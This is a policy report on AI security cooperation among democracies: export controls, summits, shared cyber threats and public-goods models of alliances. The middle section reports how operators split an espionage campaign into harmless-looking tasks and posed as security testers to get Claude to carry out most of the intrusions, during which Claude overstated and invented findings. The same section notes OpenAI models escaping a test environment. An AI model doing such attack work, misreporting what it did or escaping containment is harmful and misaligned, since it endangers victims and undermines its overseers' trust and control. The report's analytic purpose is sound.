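# Cooperation between democracies on AI security, and the risks of failing to cooperate

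## What would democracies coordinate, and what counts as non-cooperation?

Cooperation on AI security means several governments working together to deal with dangers from advanced AI. These dangers include cyberattacks that AI makes cheaper, help with weapons, the theft of models, and systems that act outside their developers' control. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies build them, but people in most countries can use them, and an attacker in one country can use one to attack a hospital or a bank in another. But each government's legal powers stop at its border, and each licenses its own exports, writes its own safety law, runs its own tests and chooses what to tell its allies.

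The democracies with the most to coordinate are the United States, the European Union and its member states, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. A collective response is what several governments achieve together against a threat. It does not require a signed agreement, and governments may sign a declaration without changing what they do. If the Netherlands withholds a machine from a buyer, the United States withholds a chip, and the buyer has no way around the two refusals, the two governments have achieved something neither could alone, even if their ministers never met.

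### Four things governments could coordinate

Governments can control chips, and the machines that make them, more easily than other AI inputs because they are physical goods from very few factories. They usually do this through export controls, which are legal rules against sending goods, software or technology to certain foreign places or persons without a government licence. Coordination mostly means matching each other's controls, since an American ban on selling a machine to China achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese firm may sell an equivalent. *Global AI Governance*, a 2024 paper by Tréhu and Jorge Ricart for the German Marshall Fund, describes Washington pressing the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own rules.

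Access to finished models is a separate matter, since a foreign customer can use a model without any hardware crossing a border. Whether that access can be cut off depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can cut off this access, and so can a government with authority over the developer, as the United States did for foreign users of two frontier models in June 2026. Neither can cut off access to an open-weight model, because the developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with enough computing power can run it.

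Safety rules specify what developers must do before and after they release a model, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities, guarding its weights or reporting what goes wrong. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, sets requirements for general-purpose models, adds more for those with high-risk capabilities, and enforces both sets with fines.

Governments can also share information, chiefly test results and incident reports. The need has grown because developers publish less. Stanford HAI reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive models. A government with no frontier developer in its country has to learn what a model can do from its own tests, from the company or from an ally. Several governments have founded AI security institutes (some call them "safety institutes")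 to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. By 2024, the American institute and the EU's AI Office had opened a dialogue.

Cooperation on one of these does not guarantee cooperation on the others. Allies may match each other's chip controls without sharing their test results.

### Degrees of non-cooperation

Non-cooperation means that a government acts in a way that affects other governments' security without consulting, matching or informing them. It does not have to be deliberate, because an agency that never thought to contact its counterpart abroad can do as much harm as one that decided against it.

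In the mildest case of non-cooperation, democracies have different rules. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart compared the EU's AI Act with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Act is a single binding regulation for 27 member states. The order directed a dozen or more agencies to write standards, many of them non-binding, though it required developers to report on models that posed risks to national security. The order treated national security as a core concern, whereas the Act exempts it because member states are responsible for their own national security. An American official who wants to discuss AI security with Europeans may therefore need to talk to the French or German government as well as EU institutions.

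Differences between countries' rules need not do harm if a developer can obey them all at once, and it helps if one test can satisfy two regulators. The EU already recognises some foreign privacy regimes as equivalent to its own without requiring them to copy its text. In *Dispatch from Bletchley Park*, Andrijanič and Lawler (2023) thought full harmonisation across legal systems was unattainable and argued for a common vocabulary instead, since governments that all favoured a "risk-based" approach disagreed about what the phrase meant. Serious problems arise when rules conflict, for instance if one government demands details of a model's weaknesses and another forbids the developer to send them abroad.

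Countries can have identical rules without cooperating. Two countries could pass the same incident-reporting law and never exchange a report. If an intruder then used an AI model to attack power companies in one country, those in the other would be unprepared.

A country goes further when it acts without consulting its allies. Even if they would have made the same decision, they get no chance to warn their own companies, prepare a substitute or close the gap through which the trade will move next. Refusing to share information is more deliberate, because an ally has asked for it and been turned down. There can be good reasons to refuse. A detailed test report may reveal how to carry out the attack it describes, or contain a company's trade secrets, and a partner whose ministries leak is unlikely to keep either secret.

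A government can also use an ally's dependence as leverage to make it do something. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart write that the United States reportedly told the Netherlands and Japan it would consider applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule unless they tightened their controls on China. That rule extends American export law to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. The episode is hard to place on a simple scale from cooperation to non-cooperation. Washington wanted matching controls, which are most of what coordination on inputs involves, and a successful threat might well have produced a tighter collective response to China. But leverage can also make allies wary of dependence. *Allies and partners*, a 2026 Atlantic Council policy brief, reports a fear among partner countries that the United States might use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement, and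 calls their worry about dependence reasonable. A government with that fear has a motive to buy less American technology, whatever it thinks about China.

These degrees measure how openly one government disregards another, not how much damage results. A little-noticed gap between two safety laws could do more damage than a public threat that nobody carries out.

### Who holds what

Democracies differ greatly in what they have to withhold from one another. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts 50 notable models produced in the United States in 2025, 30 in China, 5 in South Korea, and one each in France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong. OpenAI alone released 19. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier". The research group Epoch AI, which compiles the data, picks models by hand for technical advances, citations or historical importance. China's best models are close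 behind America's. The report's overview put the lead of Anthropic's top model at 2.7% in March 2026, and American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025.

Computing power is more lopsided. Of the AI computing power chip makers have supplied since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of its findings. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries, democratic or not. An earlier Epoch AI count, of large chip clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters, China 15%, and only marginal shares to Germany, Japan and France, which have long been among the leaders in conventional supercomputing.

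Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were located, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Ownership matters legally to allies because a data centre near Frankfurt that belongs to Microsoft is subject to German law and also, through its owner, to US government orders.

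The American position is weaker only in the machines that make chips. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* values that market at $136.2 billion, of which the Dutch company ASML took $27.5 billion, about a fifth. The rest of the top five are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML's share of sales understates its market power, because it is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. A chip maker can still reach the 7-nanometre generation with older equipment, as TrendForce (2025) explains, but below that the cost and the number of faulty chips become very hard to sustain without EUV. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, although an expansion of its production in the United States began operating in 2025.

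So the American lead in models and computing power depends on a Dutch machine and a Taiwanese factory. Both are in democracies, and both are chokepoints, meaning points in a supply network that one state controls and can close to others. An API is also a chokepoint for a country whose hospitals or banks run on American models. Britain and Canada have much less to withhold, with one notable model each in 2025 and some part of that remaining 18%.

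### Proposals and forums, 2020 to 2025

Calls for transatlantic cooperation on AI predate the current generation of models. In 2020 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, reviewed more than 260 documents and argued that joint work would serve the general good, help counter authoritarian governments and turn shared values into shared norms. Its 16 recommendations included a standing US-EU dialogue, coordinated screening of foreign investment, and talks about each other's regulations early in the drafting. *Artificial divide*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in early 2021, was more doubtful. It argued that European governments wanted cooperation mainly for the sake of ethics, while Washington wanted it mainly to counter China. The EU also had a commercial reason not to share "trustworthy AI", which it hoped to sell as a European speciality.

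The EU and the United States founded the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) at a summit in Brussels on 15 June 2021, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*. It covered AI standards, export controls, investment screening and supply chains, which made it the broadest of the forums. Its work on AI was modest and technical, consisting of a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management and a shared terminology that had reached 65 definitions by late 2023.

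In one week in the autumn of 2023, Biden signed his executive order and the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, announced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers under its Hiroshima AI Process. That same week, the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and the need for governments to work together on them (UK government, 2023). The Hiroshima code has received less attention, but the EU and the United States both endorsed it, and governments were still citing the process as ongoing in 2025.

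The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, involved a smaller group. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists ten states and the EU: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor Taiwan is included. The same participants agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes, the most durable product of the summit series. Companies also made safety commitments, and many later kept them.

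Around this time, Tréhu and Jorge Ricart proposed that the EU and the United States take a joint AI policy to other countries, using the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) and other existing groups rather than new bodies. They also warned that a new US administration might end the momentum. By then the TTC had held its sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024. The Congressional Research Service noted that this was the last one before the US election and that it was unclear whether the next administration would continue the council.

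The Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 had more than 1,000 participants, compared with a cap of 100 at Bletchley. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift in focus from safety to adoption and investment. CSIS counts 61 signatories to the final statement, while the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. China, India and Japan signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

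The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the US government reportedly also disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Britain declined partly because the declaration did too little on national security. According to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), a British spokesman said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Whether a government signs such a declaration, as China did, is therefore poor evidence of whether it will cooperate on security.

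Some European officials told CSIS afterwards that they were considering asking for the summits to end, though India had already agreed to host the next one. The TTC faded quietly. It had missed at least one scheduled meeting by early 2025, and *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, predicted that Washington would stop attending rather than abolish it. By then, no forum had produced an agreement on who abroad may use a model that its home government restricts. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is a non-binding coalition on AI supply chains.

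## Which AI security threats do democracies share?

Countries can share a threat in two ways. The same kind of attack may hit each of them separately, in which case each can defend itself and need not care much how well the others do. Or harm may spread from one country to another, so that one country's weakness endangers the rest. In late 2026, attackers using AI struck the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes these as separate attacks, so they are evidence that democracies have similar weaknesses, but not that harm spread between them. Whether harm spreads depends on the channel, and the case for a collective response is stronger where it does.

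### Attacks from abroad

The best-documented attack carried out mostly by an AI model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

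The operators chose the targets and built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program broke each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack or to decide which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

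Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, does not name the victims, and can see only how people use Claude. The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source ones. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint on access to frontier AI, reports that independent analysts considered the orchestration and the volume new.

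The attackers were using a service run by Anthropic, an American company, so a victim's government elsewhere could not close their accounts. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and passed information to authorities. A target in a third country could defend its own network, but a warning that the attack was under way had to come from abroad.

### Tests on simulated networks

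One campaign with a 2025 model is a poor guide to what later models can do. The most systematic public evidence comes from two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget for an attempt, and they saw no plateau.

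According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated enterprise attack to completing more than half of it in 18 months. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack. The models were bad at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. They also made enough noise on the network to be fairly easy to detect.

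Within weeks a model had finished such an attack. In April AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the 32-step corporate range, "The Last Ones", which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to gain full control of it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the corporate range and 3 of 10 on the industrial range, which no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts.

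AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results and an estimate of the trend. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded that trend too. The estimate is less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

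Neither range had defenders or penalized models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way through. It took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, none of which AISI had seen on its earlier ranges.

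AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test. Endpoint protection was running, but no security team was watching. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The most important flaw was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. The runs therefore show what a model can do once it is inside a network, but not whether it could have got in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

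Before these runs, Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". The runs do not strictly contradict this, since the December models began with more access than AISI intended. But the claim is now less reassuring, because many organisations rely on internal controls to contain an intruder who gets in, and in this test those controls failed every time against the newest models.

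The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The article doesn't give the number of reports, and part of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

### Common software and linked banks

Hospitals in Lyon and Toronto may run the same operating system, so a flaw in it can expose both. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's claim that a preview version of its strongest model, working without human help, discovered critical flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. When someone reports such a flaw to the software's maker, users everywhere can get a fix. A criminal group or intelligence agency that keeps the flaw as a weapon leaves all of them vulnerable, including those in the agency's own country and its allies'.

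Attacks can also spread through software itself. In 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it crippled companies in Denmark, the United States and elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a newer version of this attack, in which attackers plant malicious code in public code repositories and AI coding agents carry it into other programs without detecting it. Here one country's carelessness does become another's problem, though an organisation that installs a fix the same day is at much less risk than one that takes a month.

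Banks are linked in a different way, by the large sums they owe one another every day and settle through a few payment systems. If an attack stops a large bank from sending payments, banks abroad that were counting on the money may run short and delay their own payments, even though their computers were not attacked. Customers may then withdraw money from healthy banks that they think are next. Central banks can dampen this financial contagion by lending to banks that are sound but short of cash. But they can create only their own currency, so a European central bank may need help from the US Federal Reserve if the missing payments are in dollars.

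It is much less clear how likely AI is to set off such a chain. In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the New York arm of ICBC, a Chinese bank, disrupted the settlement of some trades in US government bonds. An attack on one country's bank can therefore disrupt another country's market, though this one did not cause a crisis. GTG-1002 targeted financial institutions among others, but it was seeking information, and Anthropic reports no disruption to payments. An AI-driven financial crisis is plausible because the mechanism is known, but for now it remains hypothetical.

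### Stolen and published models

GTG-1002 lost its access because Anthropic could see what it was doing. A group that stole the model's weights could run the model on its own computers, remove the safeguards and attack targets in any country, with no company able to notice. AISI ran the models in its December tests without their cyber safeguards, so the results give a rough idea of what a thief would gain.

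A theft from a developer in California would therefore endanger Denmark, which has no authority over how that developer guards its servers. But there is little public evidence about how likely such a theft is. A developer might not notice that someone had copied the weights, and if it did, it would have reasons not to disclose the theft.

Openly releasing a model's weights has the same effect without a crime, and the evidence for it is much better. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, has completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI thinks capabilities like those it saw in December may reach open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest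 cyber test*.

No government can recall a published model, so one government's decision to publish a model, or to let a company publish one, changes the threat for all the others. It also changes their defences, since a hospital or a ministry can run the model without a foreign company's permission. Whether a release does more harm than good depends on how well attackers can use the model compared with defenders.

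### Cheaper attacks and weaker defenders

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. In cyber security both sides want to find flaws, so a model that is good at finding them helps both. When AISI used several frontier models to test its own systems, each model found weaknesses worth fixing. A pilot of Project DROMOS, in which the NCSC uses frontier AI to search government code, uncovered hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Defenders also have some advantages, because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it and they know what normal activity on their network looks like.

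But a defender has to fix a flaw as well as find it. Someone must write the fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, which in a hospital may mean taking a system out of use. An attacker may need only one unfixed machine. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be models finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. According to FutureScot, the NCSC has also warned that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers. The tests so far don't settle whether it will, because they don't measure what happens when both sides use the same models. The British ranges had no defenders responding, and the defensive trials had no determined attacker.

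Even if the balance stayed level on average, cheaper attacks would change who gets attacked. Suppose an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and brings the attacker *V* when it succeeds. The attempt is worth making when *V* is greater than *c*/*p*. If the chance of success is one in ten and an attempt needs $20,000 of expert labour, the target must be worth more than $200,000. If the attempt needs only $200 of computing, the threshold falls to $2,000.

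These numbers are invented, though $200 is not far from the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in December. That cost covers only computing, not the work of getting into the network and around the safeguards. Most of the targets between the two thresholds are small, such as clinics, town councils and minor suppliers. Until now their best protection may have been that skilled attackers had more profitable uses for their time. These targets also tend to have the weakest defences, which raises *p* and lowers the threshold further.

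Much the same applies to states. An intelligence service with a limited number of skilled hackers has to choose its targets, and a small country's fisheries ministry is unlikely to be a priority. If an AI model does most of the hacking, the service can add the ministry to its list. A rich state can respond by searching its own code with AI and paying people to watch its networks around the clock, but a poor one has fewer specialists and is less likely to have a frontier developer at home. Even in Britain, many organisations that adopt AI to find vulnerabilities will use tools made by frontier AI firms in the short term, as a commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI points out.

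Cheap models could in principle help poorly resourced defenders most, because those defenders start with the least expertise. They would still need staff who can act on what a model finds. But according to techUK, the NCSC warns that organisations using AI to defend themselves are pulling further ahead of poorly protected ones.

### What a state can do alone

Democracies can therefore share a threat but be very unequally exposed to it, and for some channels a government can do most of the defending at home. The table sorts the threats by what each state controls.

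| Channel | What a state can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from abroad | Secure and monitor its own networks | Warnings from victims and AI developers abroad; closing attackers' accounts |
| Flaws in common software | Install fixes quickly; take old systems offline | Disclosure of the flaw; a fix from the software's maker |
| Linked financial systems | Supervise its own banks; lend in its own currency | Recovery of banks abroad; loans in foreign currency |
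| Theft of model weights | Protect developers on its own territory | Security at developers elsewhere |
| Open release | Set rules for its own developers | Release decisions in every other country |
| Biological misuse | Watch for outbreaks; stock medicines | Safeguards on foreign models; early reports of outbreaks |

The case for acting alone is strongest for everyday attacks. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 of them as nationally significant. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote services. After the December test, Haigh advised taking systems off the internet if they do not need it, fixing vulnerabilities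 within hours, monitoring constantly and practising recovery. He acknowledged that none of this was new. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* likewise recommends effective security controls as the best line of defence.

A government can require most of these basic security measures by law without consulting an ally, so the fact that countries share a threat does not mean they must act together on basic security. Signing an agreement will not make a country much safer if it neglects its own networks. Still, nobody can install a fix within hours if the software's maker, often a foreign company, has not issued one.

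Other countries' conduct matters far more for the open release of models and for developers' security, including their ability to contain their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached another firm's systems. Foreign governments can't directly control a developer's security or its release decisions, but they can ask for safeguards, offer something in return or prepare for the consequences. Attacks from abroad fall in between, because good domestic security stops many of them and a timely warning from another country helps with the rest.

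As with weight theft and financial contagion, the argument that democracies share the threat of biological misuse is stronger than the evidence. The fear is that a model could help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. An outbreak would cross borders whichever country's model had helped to cause it, so one government's safeguards could protect everyone. But a randomised trial published in February 2026, which tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with laboratory work, found no significant effect on its primary measure. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it did not test how much the far stronger models of 2026 could help a novice, or how much any model could help a trained biologist.

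## Why might governments with shared interests fail to cooperate?

Governments can agree that a threat is serious and still do less about it than they would all like. Economists treat this as a problem of public goods. A good is public if nobody can stop those who don't pay from enjoying it, or if one more person can enjoy it at little extra cost. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied the idea to NATO. Deterring an attack on one ally is supposed to protect them all, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

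The strength of that temptation depends on how the separate efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three possibilities: common protection is the sum of all efforts, only as good as the smallest effort (the weakest link), or as good as the largest (the best shot). The table illustrates each rule with invented numbers for two countries, A and B. A's net gain comes first in each cell.

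| | Efforts add up | Weaker effort sets the level | Best effort protects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Only A acts | -0.5, 1.5 | -2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Neither acts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

### When efforts add up

Suppose countries A and B can each make a contribution that takes 2 units of the contributor's resources and gives each country 1.5 units of benefit. If both contribute, each receives 3 and gives up 2, for a net gain of 1. If only A contributes, A loses 0.5 and B gains 1.5. Whatever B does, A is better off by 0.5 if it doesn't contribute, and the same is true for B. So neither contributes, and both get 0 when they could have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because A would gain by holding back even if it were certain that B would contribute.

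Incident reporting is the closest match among AI security tasks. A report takes staff time and may embarrass a company or reveal a weakness, while everyone who reads it learns a little more about how attackers work. But the fit is imperfect, because the first report of a new kind of attack may be worth more than the next fifty. A government can also share its reports only with countries that share theirs, which makes free riding much less attractive.

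Olson and Zeckhauser proposed a different remedy, in which allies share the cost of each contribution. An ally acting on its own stops spending when one more unit of defence is worth no more to it than the unit costs. The alliance as a whole would do best if spending continued until the unit's value to all members together equalled its cost. In the example, a contribution costs 2 and is worth 3 to the two countries together, but only 1.5 to the country that makes it. If A and B split the cost of every contribution, each would pay 1 for something worth 1.5, and both would want the contributions to go ahead.

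Without such an agreement, the country that values the protection most tends to pay for it. If A were larger and each contribution were worth 3 to it, A would contribute regardless of what B did, and B could benefit without contributing. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on 14 NATO members, using 1964 figures. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match). The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent.

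Portugal was an exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7 per cent, more than any other member except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser give that war as an example of a national purpose that may strengthen an alliance as a side effect. They concluded that less trust between members need not weaken an alliance, because members that want forces for their own reasons will maintain larger ones, even if they coordinate them badly. Something similar could happen with AI testing. A government that doubts its allies will share their results has a reason to found its own institute, and its allies benefit too if it publishes what it finds.

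### When the weaker effort sets the level

Now suppose that each country loses 2 by making an effort and gets 4 only if both make it. If both act, each gains 2 overall. If A acts alone, it loses 2 and B gets nothing. A country whose partner acts does better by acting too, so neither has a reason to free ride. But if A thinks B will act with probability *p*, A's expected gain from acting is 4*p* - 2, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. Two governments that both want the joint result may therefore do nothing because each doubts the other will act.

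Cooperation is harder with more partners. Suppose it requires ten countries to act, and country A thinks each of the other nine has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all nine act is only about 39 per cent, so A does better to stay out. To join, it would need to be about 93 per cent sure of each. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied Hirshleifer's three rules to computer security and found another reason why large groups struggle. A weakest-link system is only as reliable as the member with the least to gain relative to its costs, and a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member. If the members are identical, however, group size makes no difference in his model.

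Protecting model weights fits this pattern if data centres in several countries hold copies of the same model, because a thief needs to break into only one of them. It fits less well when the models differ. A thief who wants the best American model gains little from a Canadian laboratory's older one, so lax security in Canada may not matter much. Thieves may also not know which copy is easiest to steal, in which case better security at any site helps a little. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) examines such in-between cases, which it calls "weaker-link" goods, and finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation on them. A government whose companies hold all the copies has the simpler option of keeping them at home, although its allies then can't run the model themselves.

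When trust is the obstacle, one country (A) can help by acting first and letting the other (B) see it. B then gets a payoff of 2 if it acts and 0 if it doesn't, so it acts as well. Varian shows that taking turns leads to the best outcome the members would accept. Going first doesn't help when security depends on the countries' total effort, since B would still gain by leaving the work to A. Varian also notes that a legal standard of care gives everyone the same level to aim at. An agreed security standard for model weights could do the same for governments, provided they could check that the others met it.

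Sometimes the obstacle is cost. If effort cost B 5, B would not act however much it trusted A, because the result is worth only 4 to it. But A could pay 1.5 of B's costs, and each country would then come out 0.5 ahead. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, find more generally that lowering the likely costs of a single member benefits everyone, even when members don't know one another's costs. A rich country may therefore protect itself by helping a poorer ally guard its data centres.

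Hirshleifer thought that disasters resemble the weakest-link case, because a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. Olson and Zeckhauser likewise noted that Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American help grew. If governments behave the same way with AI, they may cooperate more readily after a severe attack than beforehand, when they might still have prevented it.

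### When the best effort protects everyone

Some tasks need only one capable state. In the table's last column, doing the work lowers a country's payoff by 2, and having the result raises it by 3. If A does the work and shares the result, A gains 1 and B gains 3. If B does the same work too, B's gain falls to 1 and A's stays the same.

Finding software flaws is a fairly good match. Once one team has reported a flaw and the software's maker has issued a fix, nobody needs a second team to find it. But different teams often find different flaws, so their efforts partly add up. And every organisation still has to install the fix itself.

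Countries may disagree about who pays, because each would rather benefit from the other's spending. If the work cost 4, neither country would do it alone, although the result would be worth 6 to them together. Hirshleifer found that, compared with the case where efforts add up, the shortfall tends to be worse under the best-shot rule, where only the largest effort counts, and much milder under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest effort determines the result. This depends partly on the assumptions, since in Varian's simpler model the best-shot case is no worse than the case where efforts add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments where participants moved in turn. The results strongly supported the theory, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most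 under the best-shot rule, though behaviour in a laboratory may not predict what ministries do.

The other dispute is about access. If A keeps the result to itself, A still gains 1 and B gets nothing, so B might give up anything worth less than 3, in money or policy concessions, to obtain it. A frontier model that finds software flaws puts its home government in A's position. Serving another country costs the developer comparatively little, but the developer can refuse, or its government can make it refuse.

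Access to AI systems can also be partial. According to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), American policy is moving towards "capability tiering", in which different countries could receive different versions of the same system. An ally might have a model that finds most of the flaws in its hospitals' software but misses some that an attacker with the full version could find.

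### Unequal power

Unlike the countries in the table, real allies have unequal power. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that the larger ally has the weaker bargaining position. It can't credibly threaten to abandon a small ally that spends too little, because it would itself be worse off if the common enemy took that country. A government can more credibly threaten to cut off an ally's access to AI models, because doing so wouldn't expose its own territory or its other allies.

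Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace this advantage to the way networks grow. New users tend to join the services that already have the most users, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. Leaving is then hard unless many others leave at the same time. Companies build these hubs because they are efficient, and governments later discover that they can use the hubs to put pressure on other countries.

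Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send payment instructions. European and American banks created it in 1973 to replace slow and insecure telegrams and telex messages. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without it would have struggled to do business internationally.

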